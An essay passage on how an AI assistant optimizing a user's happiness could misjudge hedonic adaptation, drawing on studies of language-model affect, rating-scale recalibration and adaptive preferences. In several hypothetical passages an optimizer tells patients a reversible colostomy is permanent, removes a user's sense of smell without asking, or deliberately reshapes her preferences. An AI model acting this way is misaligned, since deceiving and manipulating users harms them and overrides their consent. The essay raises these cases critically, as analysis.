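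In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.3. When each prompt mentioned only one outcome, most models rated gains as more intense than equal losses, whereas people in the same task rate them about equally. The amount also had little effect on the ratings. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £2 or less at 76% of the maximum on average, and wins of £6 or more at about 100%.

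When the researchers put all the outcomes in a single prompt, the two models they tested this way rated them almost in proportion to the amount of money. An assistant's choice could therefore depend on whether it scores its options separately or side by side. If it scored them separately, it might rate a box of chocolates nearly as highly as a far larger present, and ten boxes would seem better value than that present.

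Marks and Vollberg suggest that the preference for gains may come from language, because people use positive words more often than negative ones. A model without training on human approval showed the same pattern. But the researchers asked each model how it would feel, and they leave open whether the ratings would change if the model were predicting a user's feelings instead of its own.

Other results suggest that language models' answers are too cheerful. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), OpenAI's models rated their own happiness during a gambling game, and their baseline was well above people's. Liu and Kirshner (2024), in *The Futures Too Bright*, found that GPT-4's forecasts for individual people were too optimistic, and that its forecasts were less optimistic when the same data did not concern people.

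The closest thing to a test of forecasts over time uses numbers rather than feelings. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) showed models charts of a random series and asked what would come next. Each value was a fraction *ρ* of the previous one, plus noise. If *ρ* is 0.6, a value of 100 should fall on average to 60 after one step and to about 8 after five. Someone who thinks *ρ* is 0.8 will expect about 33 after five steps.

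GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted the next value in a series well. When predicting five steps ahead, they overestimated how much of the current value would remain, as people do in the same task. Giving them the equation behind the series made even their one-step forecasts worse. Ada's pleasure in her flat fades in the same way as these series, so a model that made this mistake about feelings would overestimate how long they last, an error called impact bias. But forecasting a series may differ from forecasting a person's feelings, and these three models are several generations old.

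None of these studies compared a model's predictions of how particular people would feel months after an event with how those people later said they felt. There seems to be no published test of that kind, so we don't know whether current models forecast feelings better or worse than people do.

### Two months of data

Even an unbiased forecaster would have trouble with early data. Suppose Ada adapts completely to the flat, with its effect on her happiness shrinking by 10% each month, and the assistant measures this effect without error. It sees a gain of 1 point in the first month and 0.9 in the second. If it assumes that the average of 0.95 will continue for ten years, it predicts a total of 0.95 × 120 = 114 happiness-months, when the true total is about 10.

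This is a crude method, and a better forecaster would notice the decline. The table shows what happens if the assistant extrapolates the decline in different ways. The last column is for a person who gets used to only 80% of the improvement, so her second month is 0.92 instead of 0.9.

| Assumption about the next ten years | Predicted total, complete adaptation | Predicted total, 80% adaptation |
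|---|---|---|
| The average of the two months continues | 114 | 115 |
| The gain falls by the same amount each month until it reaches zero | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| The gain falls by the same percentage each month | 10 | 12.5 |
| **True total** | **10** | **32** |

The third assumption is exactly right for someone who adapts completely, but for someone who adapts by 80% it leaves out more than half the benefit. We can't tell from two months of data which of these people Ada is. A gain of 0.92 in the second month could mean that she will get used to 80% of the improvement, or that she will get used to all of it but a little more slowly, at 8% a month. The first two months are the same in both cases, but the ten-year total is 32 if she adapts by 80% and 12.5 if she adapts completely.

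### How many people it takes

Real ratings contain a lot of noise, so the assistant's developer would have to average over many users. Suppose it compares *n* people who moved to a better flat with *n* people who didn't, and wants to detect a difference of *d* standard deviations in their happiness. The standard error of the difference is √(2/*n*) standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) gives

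*n* ≈ 16/*d*²

A difference of 0.2 standard deviations therefore takes 400 people in each group, and a difference of 0.02 takes 40,000.

Suppose a new flat raises people's happiness by one point, which equals one standard deviation, and they adapt at a rate of a tenth a month. After ten years, nothing is left of the gain if adaptation is complete, and 0.2 points are left if it is 80%. A study needs 400 people in each group to tell these two possibilities apart. In the second month they differ by only 0.02 points, so the study would need 40,000 people in each group.

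A larger sample can't fully replace a longer study. To distinguish 80% adaptation from slower but complete adaptation, the developer would need over 6 million people in each group if it measured in the third month, and about 6,000 if it measured after a year. A company with hundreds of millions of users might manage the larger sample, but it can't have ten years of data on a new product.

When researchers wait to measure an effect, they lose some of their respondents. In one of their early studies, Gilbert and colleagues questioned 57 voters at a polling station but could reach only 25 of them by telephone a month later. Apps lose users too, and if the people who stop answering are those whose pleasure has worn off, the remaining ratings will make the effect look more lasting than it is.

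Knowing how happy everyone was before they moved would help only a little. If their scores eight years apart are as weakly correlated as those in the German panel, adjusting for their starting happiness would reduce the number of people needed from 400 to about 345.

All of this concerns averages, but the lasting gain may differ between kinds of people, and Ada belongs to many kinds at once. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two equally large kinds, such as people who work at home and people who don't, the developer needs four times as many people, or 1,600 in each group.

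### Which action deserves the credit

Suppose the assistant moves Ada to a new flat in January, changes her train in March and books an evening with friends every other week. In June she gets a promotion, and in September her father falls ill. In December she rates her life 7, the same as a year earlier. The flat may have had no effect, or it may have kept a bad autumn from being worse.

In reinforcement learning, where AI systems learn by trial and error, the credit assignment problem is working out which past actions caused an outcome. It gets harder with time, because the effect of an early action shrinks while the number of other possible causes grows. An assistant that acted once a week, for example, would have taken about 520 actions after ten years.

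Learning systems commonly make the problem easier by discounting later results. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a result a year from now counts for about 2.6% as much as the same result today. Discounting makes learning faster and more stable, but the system then gives almost no weight to the flat's second year, even if it can forecast it perfectly. The designer can choose a factor closer to 1, but this exposes the system to more of the noise.

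The assistant can also overestimate the effect of its actions because it acts when help seems most needed. If it books an evening with friends whenever Ada seems low, her mood will usually improve afterwards because low moods tend to pass, so the evenings will look more effective than they are. Spreading the same evenings evenly over the year would give a smaller but more accurate estimate of their effect.

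Random assignment makes it much easier to separate an action's effects from those of other life events. If a developer offered better flats to a random half of 10,000 willing users, promotions and illnesses would be about equally common in both halves, and any lasting difference would come from the offer. The Swedish lottery study worked for this reason. But few companies will give away flats at random, and the experiment would have to run for years.

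### Could long records solve the problem?

An AI system could still forecast welfare effects much better than people do. People's mistakes about their feelings are partly systematic, and an AI system with enough data can correct the systematic part. It can also look up how thousands of people felt five years after a divorce, which no person could remember. The Happier Lives Institute recommends asking people who live with a condition, and measuring their wellbeing repeatedly and over longer periods. A widely used assistant could do this more cheaply than any survey.

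Some of the evidence on language models supports this. The plain regression, trained on real answers, beat all four models. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that the models' predictions improved substantially when they received research findings from countries underrepresented in their training text, though a gap remained. Bini and colleagues found that larger and newer models reasoned better about probabilities, so later models may not repeat the mistakes of those from 2024.

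Developers have also started building tools that would collect such records. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026) reviews applications that use language models to support people's emotional wellbeing in everyday life over long periods.

Forecasting the effects of an action takes more than accurate predictions of how people are doing now. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports 93.8% accuracy in classifying people's life satisfaction. Its macro F1 score, which weights every category equally regardless of size, was only 73%. A gap like that usually means that a model does well on the largest category and much worse on the rest. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would only show who is satisfied today, and Ada's assistant has to predict how her satisfaction would change if she moved.

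Long-term records already exist for events such as marriage, widowhood and unemployment, and an assistant that used them would probably forecast the average effect better than the people concerned. These events are an exception to the claim that forecasts rely on early data. Less long-term data exists for flats and trains, but a patient developer could collect it, as could researchers running trials of AI advice if they followed participants for long enough.

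Nobody has ten years of data on how a new kind of action affects happiness, such as talking daily with an AI companion released this year. An optimizer is likely to favour such actions because it picks the action with the highest forecast, and forecasts are most likely to be far too high when there are no later data to correct them. If the assistant knows that the pleasure of a flat fades but has only two months of data on some new entertainment, it may forecast 10 happiness-months from the flat and 114 from the entertainment. It would then choose the entertainment, even if the pleasure of both would fade at the same rate.

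## Whether feelings returned to baseline or the scale moved

Suppose Ada rates her happiness at 6 before she moves, 8 in her first month in the new flat and 6 a year later. She may have got used to the flat, or she may be as happy as she was in the first month but stricter about what deserves an 8. The second possibility is called scale recalibration, a change in what a person means by a given number on a happiness scale. The panel studies rely on such ratings, so recalibration could account for some of what looks like adaptation in them.

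The problem is easiest to see in an equation:

*r* = *α* + *β*·*h*

Here *r* is the number Ada reports, *h* is how she feels, *α* is her general leniency, and *β* is how many points she gives for each unit of feeling. If she starts with *α* = 0 and *β* = 1, her first two ratings mean that *h* rose from 6 to 8. Her third rating fits *h* = 6 if her scale hasn't changed. It fits *h* = 8 equally well if she now marks everything two points lower (*α* = −2) or has stretched the scale so that each point covers more feeling (*β* = 0.75). Further ratings don't help, because each one adds one known number (*r*) and up to three unknown ones (*h*, *α* and *β*).

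Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, compares people to teachers who agree about an essay but give it different grades. Ada would be both the lenient teacher and the strict one, a year apart. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, describe the two explanations in terms of aspirations. On the hedonic treadmill, rising aspirations make people feel less satisfied, whereas with recalibration they lower only the number people report. Prati and Senik think that both probably happen and that ratings alone can't show how much each contributes.

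### From patients to migrants

Health researchers took up the problem early because seriously ill people often revise their standards. They call the general phenomenon response shift. In an influential 1999 paper, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz divided it into three kinds of change: scale recalibration, which is a change in a patient's internal standards; a change in the patient's priorities; and a change in what the patient takes quality of life to be.

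One of Fabian's examples shows how hard it is to tell a change in feelings from a change in the scale. A man in the early stages of chemotherapy said that his illness limited his hobbies "quite a bit", because gardening had become very difficult. Four weeks later he couldn't garden at all, but he had taken up reading, and his answer was "a little". He may have discovered that he liked reading, which would be a real improvement, or he may have been answering a different question. A meta-analysis of 19 studies of patients found that response shifts were common but generally small, and that they varied in direction.

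For happiness surveys, the most suggestive case is a study of Tongans who applied for New Zealand visas, which New Zealand awards by lottery. Researchers asked them to place themselves on a ladder from the poorest people to the rich. The winners' real incomes rose after they migrated, yet they placed themselves no higher than the losers did. The winners also placed their old life in Tonga 0.75 rungs below their present one. Income can be measured independently, so we know the flat ratings missed a real gain. But the migrants were probably comparing themselves with richer neighbours, and if that comparison also made them feel worse, they lost part of the gain in how they felt too.

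### Remembered progress

Prati and Senik apply the same idea to half a century of American surveys, in which people rated their present life and their life five years earlier. In 1959 the average rating of present life was 6.58. In 1964 people rating their lives in 1959 gave an average of 5.92. If they remembered correctly, they were now giving the same lives a lower number, so a given number on the scale had come to require a better life.

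Prati and Senik estimated the memory error. They asked 1,647 Americans to rate their lives and, two weeks later, to rate how their lives had been at the time of the first survey. The remembered ratings averaged 0.12 points lower than the originals. Two weeks is presumably too short for standards to change, so Prati and Senik treat this difference as pure memory error. Subtracting it from the gap of 0.66 leaves 0.54 points of recalibration between 1959 and 1964.

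The corrections through 2008 add up to a rough doubling of Americans' satisfaction if the whole scale shifted upward. If the bottom stayed fixed and the top rose, the average in 2008 was 17.2 in the units of the 1959 scale, which had a maximum of 10. Prati and Senik don't believe either figure, because the calculation assumes that nobody adapted. They consider it equally extreme to take the uncorrected ratings at face value, which means assuming that nobody recalibrated, and they think the truth is probably in between.

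The correction depends heavily on people remembering as accurately over five years as over two weeks. Prati and Senik tested this by asking people which income bracket they had been in one and two years earlier, and found similar average errors for both. But people can look up their past income more easily than their past satisfaction, and the test covered only two years. After Prati and Senik allow for memory error, the American correction averages about 0.62 points per five-year period. If people underrate their lives of five years ago by 0.74 points instead of 0.12, the correction almost disappears.

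The error may be larger. In *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?*, the same two economists found that feeling happy today seems to imply feeling better than yesterday. Fabian describes a study-skills course that didn't improve students' skills. Students who rated themselves 6 out of 10 afterwards remembered having been a 4, apparently because they assumed the course must have helped. Richard Easterlin suggested another reason people remember progress: they recall their old income but judge it by their present aspirations. Ada could similarly remember her old flat as a 4 because it looks dark to her now, although it didn't bother her then.

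The method gives more plausible results for events that should make people less satisfied. Ukrainians' average life satisfaction was the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018, but the corrected average was almost two points lower in 2023. The two surveys questioned different people, and millions had left the country in between. Still, it seems more likely that Ukrainians had lowered their standards than that the war had not made their lives worse.

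The correction also changes the estimates for some life events to which people seemed to adapt quickly. In German data from the 1980s, reported satisfaction fell by 0.15 points over the year when a child was born. Correcting for a stretched scale turned this into a gain of 0.20, and correcting for a shifted one brought it close to zero. The gain from marriage rose from 0.21 to between 0.39 and 0.62. Job loss remained clearly bad under every assumption. Recalibration seems to be a bigger problem for small effects than for large ones, and the effect of a better flat is probably small.

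### The case for a stable scale

Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, argues that people have good reason not to change their scale. Survey respondents want to be understood but can't agree with the reader beforehand on what each number means. The obvious solution is to use equal steps between numbers and let the ends of the scale stand for the realistic limits of happiness. A respondent who changed the meaning of an 8 without saying so would mislead the reader.

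This shows how a careful respondent would answer, but Ada could recalibrate without noticing. The wording of some questions even encourages this. The American surveys define the top of the scale as "the best possible life for you", and people's idea of that life can change. When Prati and Senik asked, 42% of Americans said their idea of the best possible life had risen over the past five years, and 20% said it had fallen. About 30% saw no change at either end of the scale.

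Plant also argues that if people generally recalibrated how they use the scale, their ratings should recover as well after disability or unemployment as they do after bereavement, but they don't. A simpler explanation is that people get used to some things and not to others.

Recalibration may be uneven too, which would weaken this argument. Kaiser (2021) used British panel data in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports* and found that events usually move people's standards in the same direction as their satisfaction, especially unemployment and widowhood. If so, widowed people come to judge their lives more leniently, and their recovery is less complete than it looks. Unemployed people would also be worse off than they report, even though their ratings hardly recover.

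Still, the overall distortion may be modest. Plant reports another of Kaiser's analyses, in which about 6,000 of 75,000 answers were inconsistent because people said that life had improved when their ratings had fallen, or the reverse. Even when Kaiser attributed all of these to recalibration, no factor switched between raising and lowering satisfaction. Fabian had 1,328 people draw a graph of their satisfaction over ten years and also rate the beginning and the end. The graph and the ratings disagreed seriously for 13.6% of them, and some of those people may just have been careless. But the graphs showed less adaptation than the panels do. Of 640 people who drew substantial ups and downs, only 75 ended about where they had started.

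### Are the steps equal?

Happiness scales can also mislead even if nobody changes how they use them. The numbers rank feelings, but the step from 8 to 9 may be larger than the step from 5 to 6. Suppose two tenants of a quiet flat both report 7, and two tenants of a flat above a lively square report 4 and 9. The quiet flat has the higher average, 7 against 6.5. If we measured the feelings in equal units and 4 and 7 stayed the same but 9 became 12, the lively flat would have the higher average, 8 against 7.

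Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that this kind of reversal is almost always possible. A ranking of two groups is safe only under strict conditions, and the data did not meet them in any of the nine areas of happiness research they examined, including the effects of marriage, children and disability. They also point out that people who give the same answer can feel quite different, which makes the conditions harder to meet.

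Unequal steps between the points on a happiness scale could reverse a finding, but the steps required may be absurdly unequal. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, therefore ran experiments on how people use scales and found that the steps are only somewhat unequal. They then reanalysed 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About 60% of the results could change sign if steps of any size were allowed, and about 20% if the steps were only as unequal as people plausibly use. Results from natural experiments were considerably less likely to change sign.

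The sizes of effects were much less reliable than their signs. Under plausible scales, the harm of unemployment relative to the benefit of income could vary by a factor of ten. This is a bigger problem for an AI system than for most researchers. Ada's assistant can already identify a better flat and a faster train as improvements, but to spend a fixed budget it needs to estimate how much better one is than the other. Unequal steps on the scale distort that estimate most.

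Unequal steps between the points on a happiness scale can't make a lasting gain look like a full return to baseline. If a group of tenants gives the same mix of answers a year after moving as before, the averages are equal however uneven the steps are. A lasting gain could be hidden only if the numbers changed meaning between the two dates or the gain was too small to change anyone's answer.

### Ways to tell feeling from reporting

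Researchers can ask people to rate a vignette, a short description of someone else's life. One describes John, a 63-year-old widower with heart problems, a tight budget and ten grandchildren who visit him. If Ada gives John a 6 before she moves and a 5 afterwards, she may have become stricter. This assumes that she uses the same scale for John and herself, and that she still imagines his life in the same way. Plant notes that about 30% of Germans thought John satisfied and 20% thought him dissatisfied, so people imagine him differently. Ada might also have come to think that money matters more, which would change her opinion of John's life rather than her scale. Some researchers avoid opinions about lives by having people rate things like the brightness of a light, but then they have to assume that Ada is as strict in rating happiness as in rating brightness.

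Harrison (2025) used five life events, including separation, bereavement and unemployment, as a yardstick in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, which draws on about 650,000 German interviews from 1991 to 2022. The events' average effect on satisfaction in the first year shrank by about 35%. If the events feel the same as they used to, each point on the scale now covers about 1.5 times as much feeling as before (1/0.65). But the effect may instead have shrunk because losing a job or a partner became easier to bear. Harrison adjusted for people's ages and for how common each event was, although that accounts for only some of the reasons this could have happened.

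The stretching Harrison estimates is also slow, at roughly 1.5% a year. Prati and Senik's corrections for a shifted scale come to about 0.12 points a year in both France and the United States. Drift this slow matters over decades, but it can't explain why Ada's rating fell from 8 to 6 in a year. If her scale moved that far, the flat must have caused the shift, and Harrison's method isn't designed to detect shifts of that kind.

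Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald reported in 2022 that a single satisfaction rating helps to predict decisions such as leaving a job or a partner. The ratings are therefore informative, though their meaning could still change over time. Harrison tested for such a change in *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*. If a 4 now stands for a better life than it used to, people who report a 4 should have less reason to leave, and ratings should predict leaving less well. Harrison found instead that they predicted it slightly better. Readers objected that a stretched scale can make the link either stronger or weaker, depending on how leaving varies with happiness. Harrison agreed that the result was only weak evidence against a shifted scale and little evidence about a stretched one.

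Offering to move Ada back to her old flat is a poor behavioural test of whether she still enjoys the new one. She would probably refuse if she did, but she would also refuse if she had adapted completely, because the old flat would now feel like a loss.

Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger assumed that recalibration affects people's judgments of their lives as a whole but not their reports of present feeling. If people do recalibrate, life circumstances should then affect satisfaction less than they affect feelings. According to Harrison, Kahneman and Krueger found similar effects on both and concluded that there was "scant evidence" for recalibration. The Swedish lottery winners don't fit the prediction either, since their satisfaction stayed high while their reported happiness barely rose. But people also use a scale to report present feelings, and Ada could become stricter about that one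 too.

Physiological measures such as hormone levels don't depend on how people interpret a rating scale. Prati and Senik cite research finding that the brain's reward circuits reduce their dopamine receptors to prevent overstimulation, so at least part of the response to reward does adapt. But these signals are hard to convert into a measure of happiness, because researchers learn what they mean by comparing them with what people say they feel, and that comparison requires a scale that hasn't moved.

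None of these methods is conclusive, but their assumptions differ, so agreement between several would be considerable evidence. An assistant could also make Ada's scale less likely to move. Fabian suggests having people describe what each number means to them, which would let the assistant compare her descriptions from year to year. Another option is to define 0 and 10 as the worst and best periods of her own life. Fabian has reservations about this, particularly for young people, because it leaves out lives they can imagine but haven't yet had.

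### What a wrong guess costs

In the simple model, the flat is worth about 10 happiness-months over ten years if Ada's ratings accurately reflect how she feels. If her feeling stays one point higher and only her standards rise, it is worth 120. An assistant that assumes the ratings are accurate could undervalue the flat by a factor of twelve and spend the money on something whose benefit fades. Human decision-makers run the same risk. The Happier Lives Institute has based its estimates of charities' cost-effectiveness on satisfaction scores without correcting them for recalibration, according to *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation*.

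Correcting for a change in scale can mislead an assistant just as badly. Suppose Ada has adapted completely but now remembers her old life as a 5, though she rated it a 6 at the time. An assistant that relies on her memory will conclude that her scale has moved by a point and credit the flat with 110 happiness-months that she never feels. It may then keep buying her improvements that she soon stops enjoying, and count each one as a lasting success.

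If the assistant can't tell which is true, it can weigh the two cases by their probabilities. With a probability *p* that only the scale moved, the flat's expected value is 10 + 110*p*. A one-in-five chance raises it from 10 to 32, as much as the difference between complete and 80% adaptation. The evidence so far doesn't justify a confident value of *p* for flats. Kaiser's results suggest that *p* differs between kinds of events, so the assistant can't apply a single correction to everything it might do.

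The same uncertainty affects losses. If Ada drifts away from her friends and her ratings dip and then recover, she may have found other things to enjoy, or she may have forgotten how good an 8 used to feel. An assistant that assumes she has adapted will conclude from her recovered ratings that she can do without the evenings out.

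## Whether a loss that people adapt to is still a loss

Suppose Ada loses something she values and her ratings dip and then recover. Suppose also that her scale hasn't moved, so she really does feel as good as she did before. An optimizer that counts only happiness would reason about her loss like this:

1. Only felt happiness counts.
2. People recover their happiness after losing X.
3. So losing X costs only the unhappiness of the transition.

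The first premise is about what is good for people, and the second is about psychology. If both are true, the conclusion follows, at least when losing X doesn't shorten the person's life or make anyone else unhappy.

### A great loss against a small annoyance

Suppose Ada gets mild headaches that lower her happiness by 0.2 points and never bother her any less. A drug would cure them but permanently destroy her sense of smell. Losing it would lower her happiness by one point at first, and she would adapt at a rate of a tenth a month (*λ* = 0.1). These numbers are invented to illustrate what the argument implies.

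| Cost in happiness-months after | Headaches | Loss of smell, complete adaptation | Loss of smell, 80% adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.4 | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| 10 years | 24 | 10 | 32 |
| 40 years | 96 | 10 | 104 |

If Ada adapts completely, losing her sense of smell takes away about 10 happiness-months in total, while the headaches would take away 24 over ten years, so the optimizer gives her the drug. Over forty years, it would accept a loss more than nine times as large to get rid of the same headaches.

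An optimizer that considered only the first year would preserve her sense of smell, because the headaches take about four years to do more total harm than losing it would. Over ten years, the drug is the better option only if she adapts to more than about 87% of the loss.

### How fully people recover

Some conditions seem to resist adaptation. Patients usually rate life with their own condition higher than other people do, but Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that people who had pain rated it worse than people who didn't.

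Kidney failure is closer to Ada's loss of smell. Dialysis patients, whose blood a machine filters for about three hours three times a week, report moods nearly as good as healthy people's. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) sampled the moods of 49 patients and 49 matched healthy people for a week. On a scale from −2 to 2, the patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy people 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

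This is impressive, but it doesn't show that patients adapt completely. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.23 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by about 1.2 points. If it does so at first, a remaining gap of 0.13 would mean that patients adapt to 89% of the drop, and a gap of 0.23 would mean 81%. Over ten years, 89% adaptation would favour Ada's drug, but 81% wouldn't. The panel studies are even less encouraging, since they found a lasting fall in life satisfaction after severe disability.

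The patients may also have rated their moods more leniently than healthy people would. Riis and colleagues doubted this but couldn't rule it out. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a test with other illnesses. People with diabetes or emphysema rated life with their illness higher than healthy people did. But both groups used the scale in the same way when they rated 26 other circumstances, such as dandruff, a long commute and an unpleasant boss, so general leniency doesn't explain the difference.

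People also seem to adapt better when they know a loss is permanent. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed 71 patients after a colostomy or similar operation, in which a surgeon reroutes the bowel through an opening in the abdomen so that waste empties into a bag. The operation was permanent for 30 patients, and the other 41 could hope to have it reversed. Over six months, the permanent group's average rating of their lives rose from 5.57 to 6.89 on a scale from 0 to 10. The other group's average fell from 5.80 to 5.29, which may have been due to chance.

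An optimizer that relied on these numbers alone would choose the permanent operation, or might tell patients with a reversible colostomy that it was permanent. Smith and colleagues don't think doctors should recommend permanent colostomies when temporary ones are possible. The numbers are also incomplete. Only 45 patients returned the last survey, and the analysis left out ratings made after a reversal, when the benefit of a temporary colostomy would appear.

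### What patients would give up for a cure

If people with a colostomy feel about as good as everyone else, a hedonist would expect them to give up little for a cure. Loewenstein and Ubel report that they would give up a lot. When researchers asked colostomy patients to imagine that they had ten years to live, the median patient was willing to give up 18 months of that time to live the rest with normal bowel function. Many dialysis patients would give up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys.

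Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that patients care about parts of life that mood doesn't capture, such as the range of things they are able to do. But patients may instead care only about mood and make large sacrifices because they overestimate how happy a cure would make them. Riis and colleagues asked their dialysis patients to estimate their mood if they had never had kidney disease. The average estimate was 1.16, well above the average of 0.83 among healthy people. Someone who believed that estimate and cared only about total mood would consider 72 healthy months as good as 120 months on dialysis (72 × 1.16 ≈ 120 × 0.70). He would give up about 48 months for a cure, more than the typical colostomy patient offered.

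Loewenstein and Ubel have some evidence against this explanation. They asked people to recall good and bad events and consider whether their feelings had faded faster than expected. Afterwards, people gave higher ratings to the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg. But in another experiment, the same exercise had no significant effect on how many years of life people would give up, or how great a risk of death they would accept, to avoid paraplegia, amputation, a colostomy or chronic pain. They apparently wanted to avoid these conditions for reasons besides the misery they expected. These people were imagining the conditions, though, and patients who have lived with one for years may think differently.

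People who have lived both with and without a colostomy should be the best judges of how it affects their lives, but they may misremember what it was like. In *Misremembering colostomies*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 current and former patients, including 100 whose colostomies had been reversed. The former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as little as the general public. Smith and colleagues suspect that the former patients relied on a theory of how bad it must have been rather than on accurate memories. *It must be awful for them* suggests that patients and healthy people may instead judge the same condition from different starting points, and that neither group is simply wrong.

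### Sour grapes

The assistant could avoid relying on the first premise by considering what Ada wants instead of how she feels. If she still wants her sense of smell back after ten years, she has still lost something. However, people's wants adapt to a loss just as their feelings do.

Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If what matters is whether the fox gets what he wants, keeping him from the grapes does him no harm. But he stopped wanting them only because he believed he couldn't have them, so it seems odd to justify keeping them from him by pointing to his preferences. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that we can satisfy a preference by changing the facts to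 fit it or by changing the preference to fit the facts. The fox does the second to himself, and an AI assistant might do it to a user on purpose.

According to *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster thinks people unconsciously stop wanting what is out of reach because wanting it is uncomfortable. He objects to this process whether or not the thing they wanted was good for them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks this objection is too broad. Many children want to fly like birds, and they are probably better off when they stop. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum writes that as a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. She gave this up when she found out what she could actually achieve, much as a short adult gives up on professional basketball.

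Nussbaum argues that we can tell harmless adaptation from harmful adaptation only if we already have a view about which things people have a right to. It would matter much more if Ada stopped wanting friends than if she stopped wanting to fly. An assistant that followed Nussbaum would therefore need a list of important goods, and it would have to count losing one of them as a loss even after Ada stopped minding.

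One worry is that the list is paternalistic, since someone has to write it. Nussbaum responds that people should be able to have these goods but free to decline them. She also gives weight to what people think once they have tried something better. In a village in Andhra Pradesh, malnourished women without a reliable supply of clean water had not thought of their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme taught them otherwise. Afterwards they demanded clean water and a health visitor, and they would not have gone back to their old conditions.

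This kind of endorsement helps, but people also adapt to improvements, and someone used to her new life will often prefer it whether or not it is better. The women have a stronger case because clean water prevents disease, which matters on almost any view of what is good for people.

### Contented deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen attacks the first premise most directly. In *The Standard of Living* (1985), he imagines someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied with his life because of religion, propaganda or social pressure. Sen finds it hard to believe that this person is doing well. He accepts that happiness is valuable, but denies that it is the only thing that matters. He also notes that someone can learn to be happy without a thing and still value it. For example, Ada could be perfectly cheerful and still think it a pity that she can't smell coffee.

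Sen's best-known evidence, which Nussbaum recounts, is weaker than the thought experiment. It comes from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Among widowers, 45.6% rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows in India tend to have worse health and nutrition. The widows had apparently come to accept poor health as normal.

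*Which problem of adaptation* separates two arguments that people often treat as one. The first is that happiness can't be all that matters, because someone can be happy and badly off. The second is that we can't measure happiness well once people have adapted. The widows' survey answers don't clearly support either argument, since the widows were asked about their health rather than their happiness. The answers do show that people's own ratings can miss a serious problem, but nobody knows how the widows felt from day to day. A hedonist can say that hunger and illness made them miserable and that they were asked the wrong question.

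Nussbaum describes one injustice that a measure of happiness would detect and another that it might miss. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought abuse was part of a woman's lot, but she also found it painful, so a good measure of her feelings would have detected the harm. Jayamma did heavier work than the men at a brick kiln for less pay, and it did not strike her as wrong. If she really was untroubled, a measure of happiness would miss the injustice. An AI assistant that aimed only to improve her mood would have no reason to help her get equal pay, unless the extra money made her happier.

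### Taking adapted happiness at face value

Some disability scholars distrust arguments like Sen's when people apply them to disability. Disabled people who say their lives are good know those lives from experience, and outsiders have often misjudged such lives, as the forecasts about dialysis show. If outsiders can dismiss contentment as mere adaptation, nothing disabled people say about their own happiness will count as evidence.

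Lawyers have argued about this because an injured person can sometimes claim damages for lost enjoyment of life. Swedloff (2014) cites several contributions to the debate. Samuel Bagenstos and Margo Schlanger oppose such damages for disability, partly because they reinforce the belief that disability is a tragedy. Cass Sunstein writes that juries are likely to overestimate the effect of injuries on happiness. Ubel and Loewenstein reply that awards for pain and suffering shouldn't be only about pain and suffering.

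Someone can believe that disabled people live as well as anyone else and still refuse to give Ada the drug. If the assistant moved her to another town while she slept, she would have reason to complain even if the new town were just as pleasant, because nobody asked her and she would have to rebuild her habits. An assistant that takes adapted happiness at face value shouldn't treat people who can't smell as unfortunate, but it still needs Ada's permission before taking away her sense of smell.

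Hedonists can accept the optimizer's argument as it stands. Suppose Ada now enjoys dinner as much as ever and never feels a pang when someone mentions the smell of rain. It is hard to say what is still bad for her. We may recoil because we picture her first month, which is the same mistake healthy people make when they imagine life on dialysis. Hedonists can also point out that a health service guided by measured mood would spend more on depression and pain, which continue to make people feel bad. Riis and colleagues suggest that moods could reasonably influence how conditions such as depression and paraplegia are prioritized against each other.

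Loewenstein and Ubel think this would go badly wrong, because such a service might save money by doing less to prevent spinal injuries and amputations. A hedonist can answer that the transition is terrible for thousands of people and that many never fully recover. But this answer depends on how slowly people adapt. If a pill made people adapt twice as fast, Ada would lose 5 happiness-months instead of 10 after losing her sense of smell, although the loss itself would be the same. A committed hedonist will say that the loss is half as bad, and most other people will probably disagree.

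### Feelings that ought to fade

In *Take in Your Hen*, published in *Philosophers' Imprint*, Gregory (2026) asks whether adaptation is itself a mistake. The paper starts from the idea that happiness can be fitting or unfitting, as fear is fitting when directed at cancer but not at a house spider. It seems fitting to be happy to the extent that one's circumstances are good. If so, Ada's delight in her flat should last as long as the flat stays good, and her sadness about a permanent loss should not fade.

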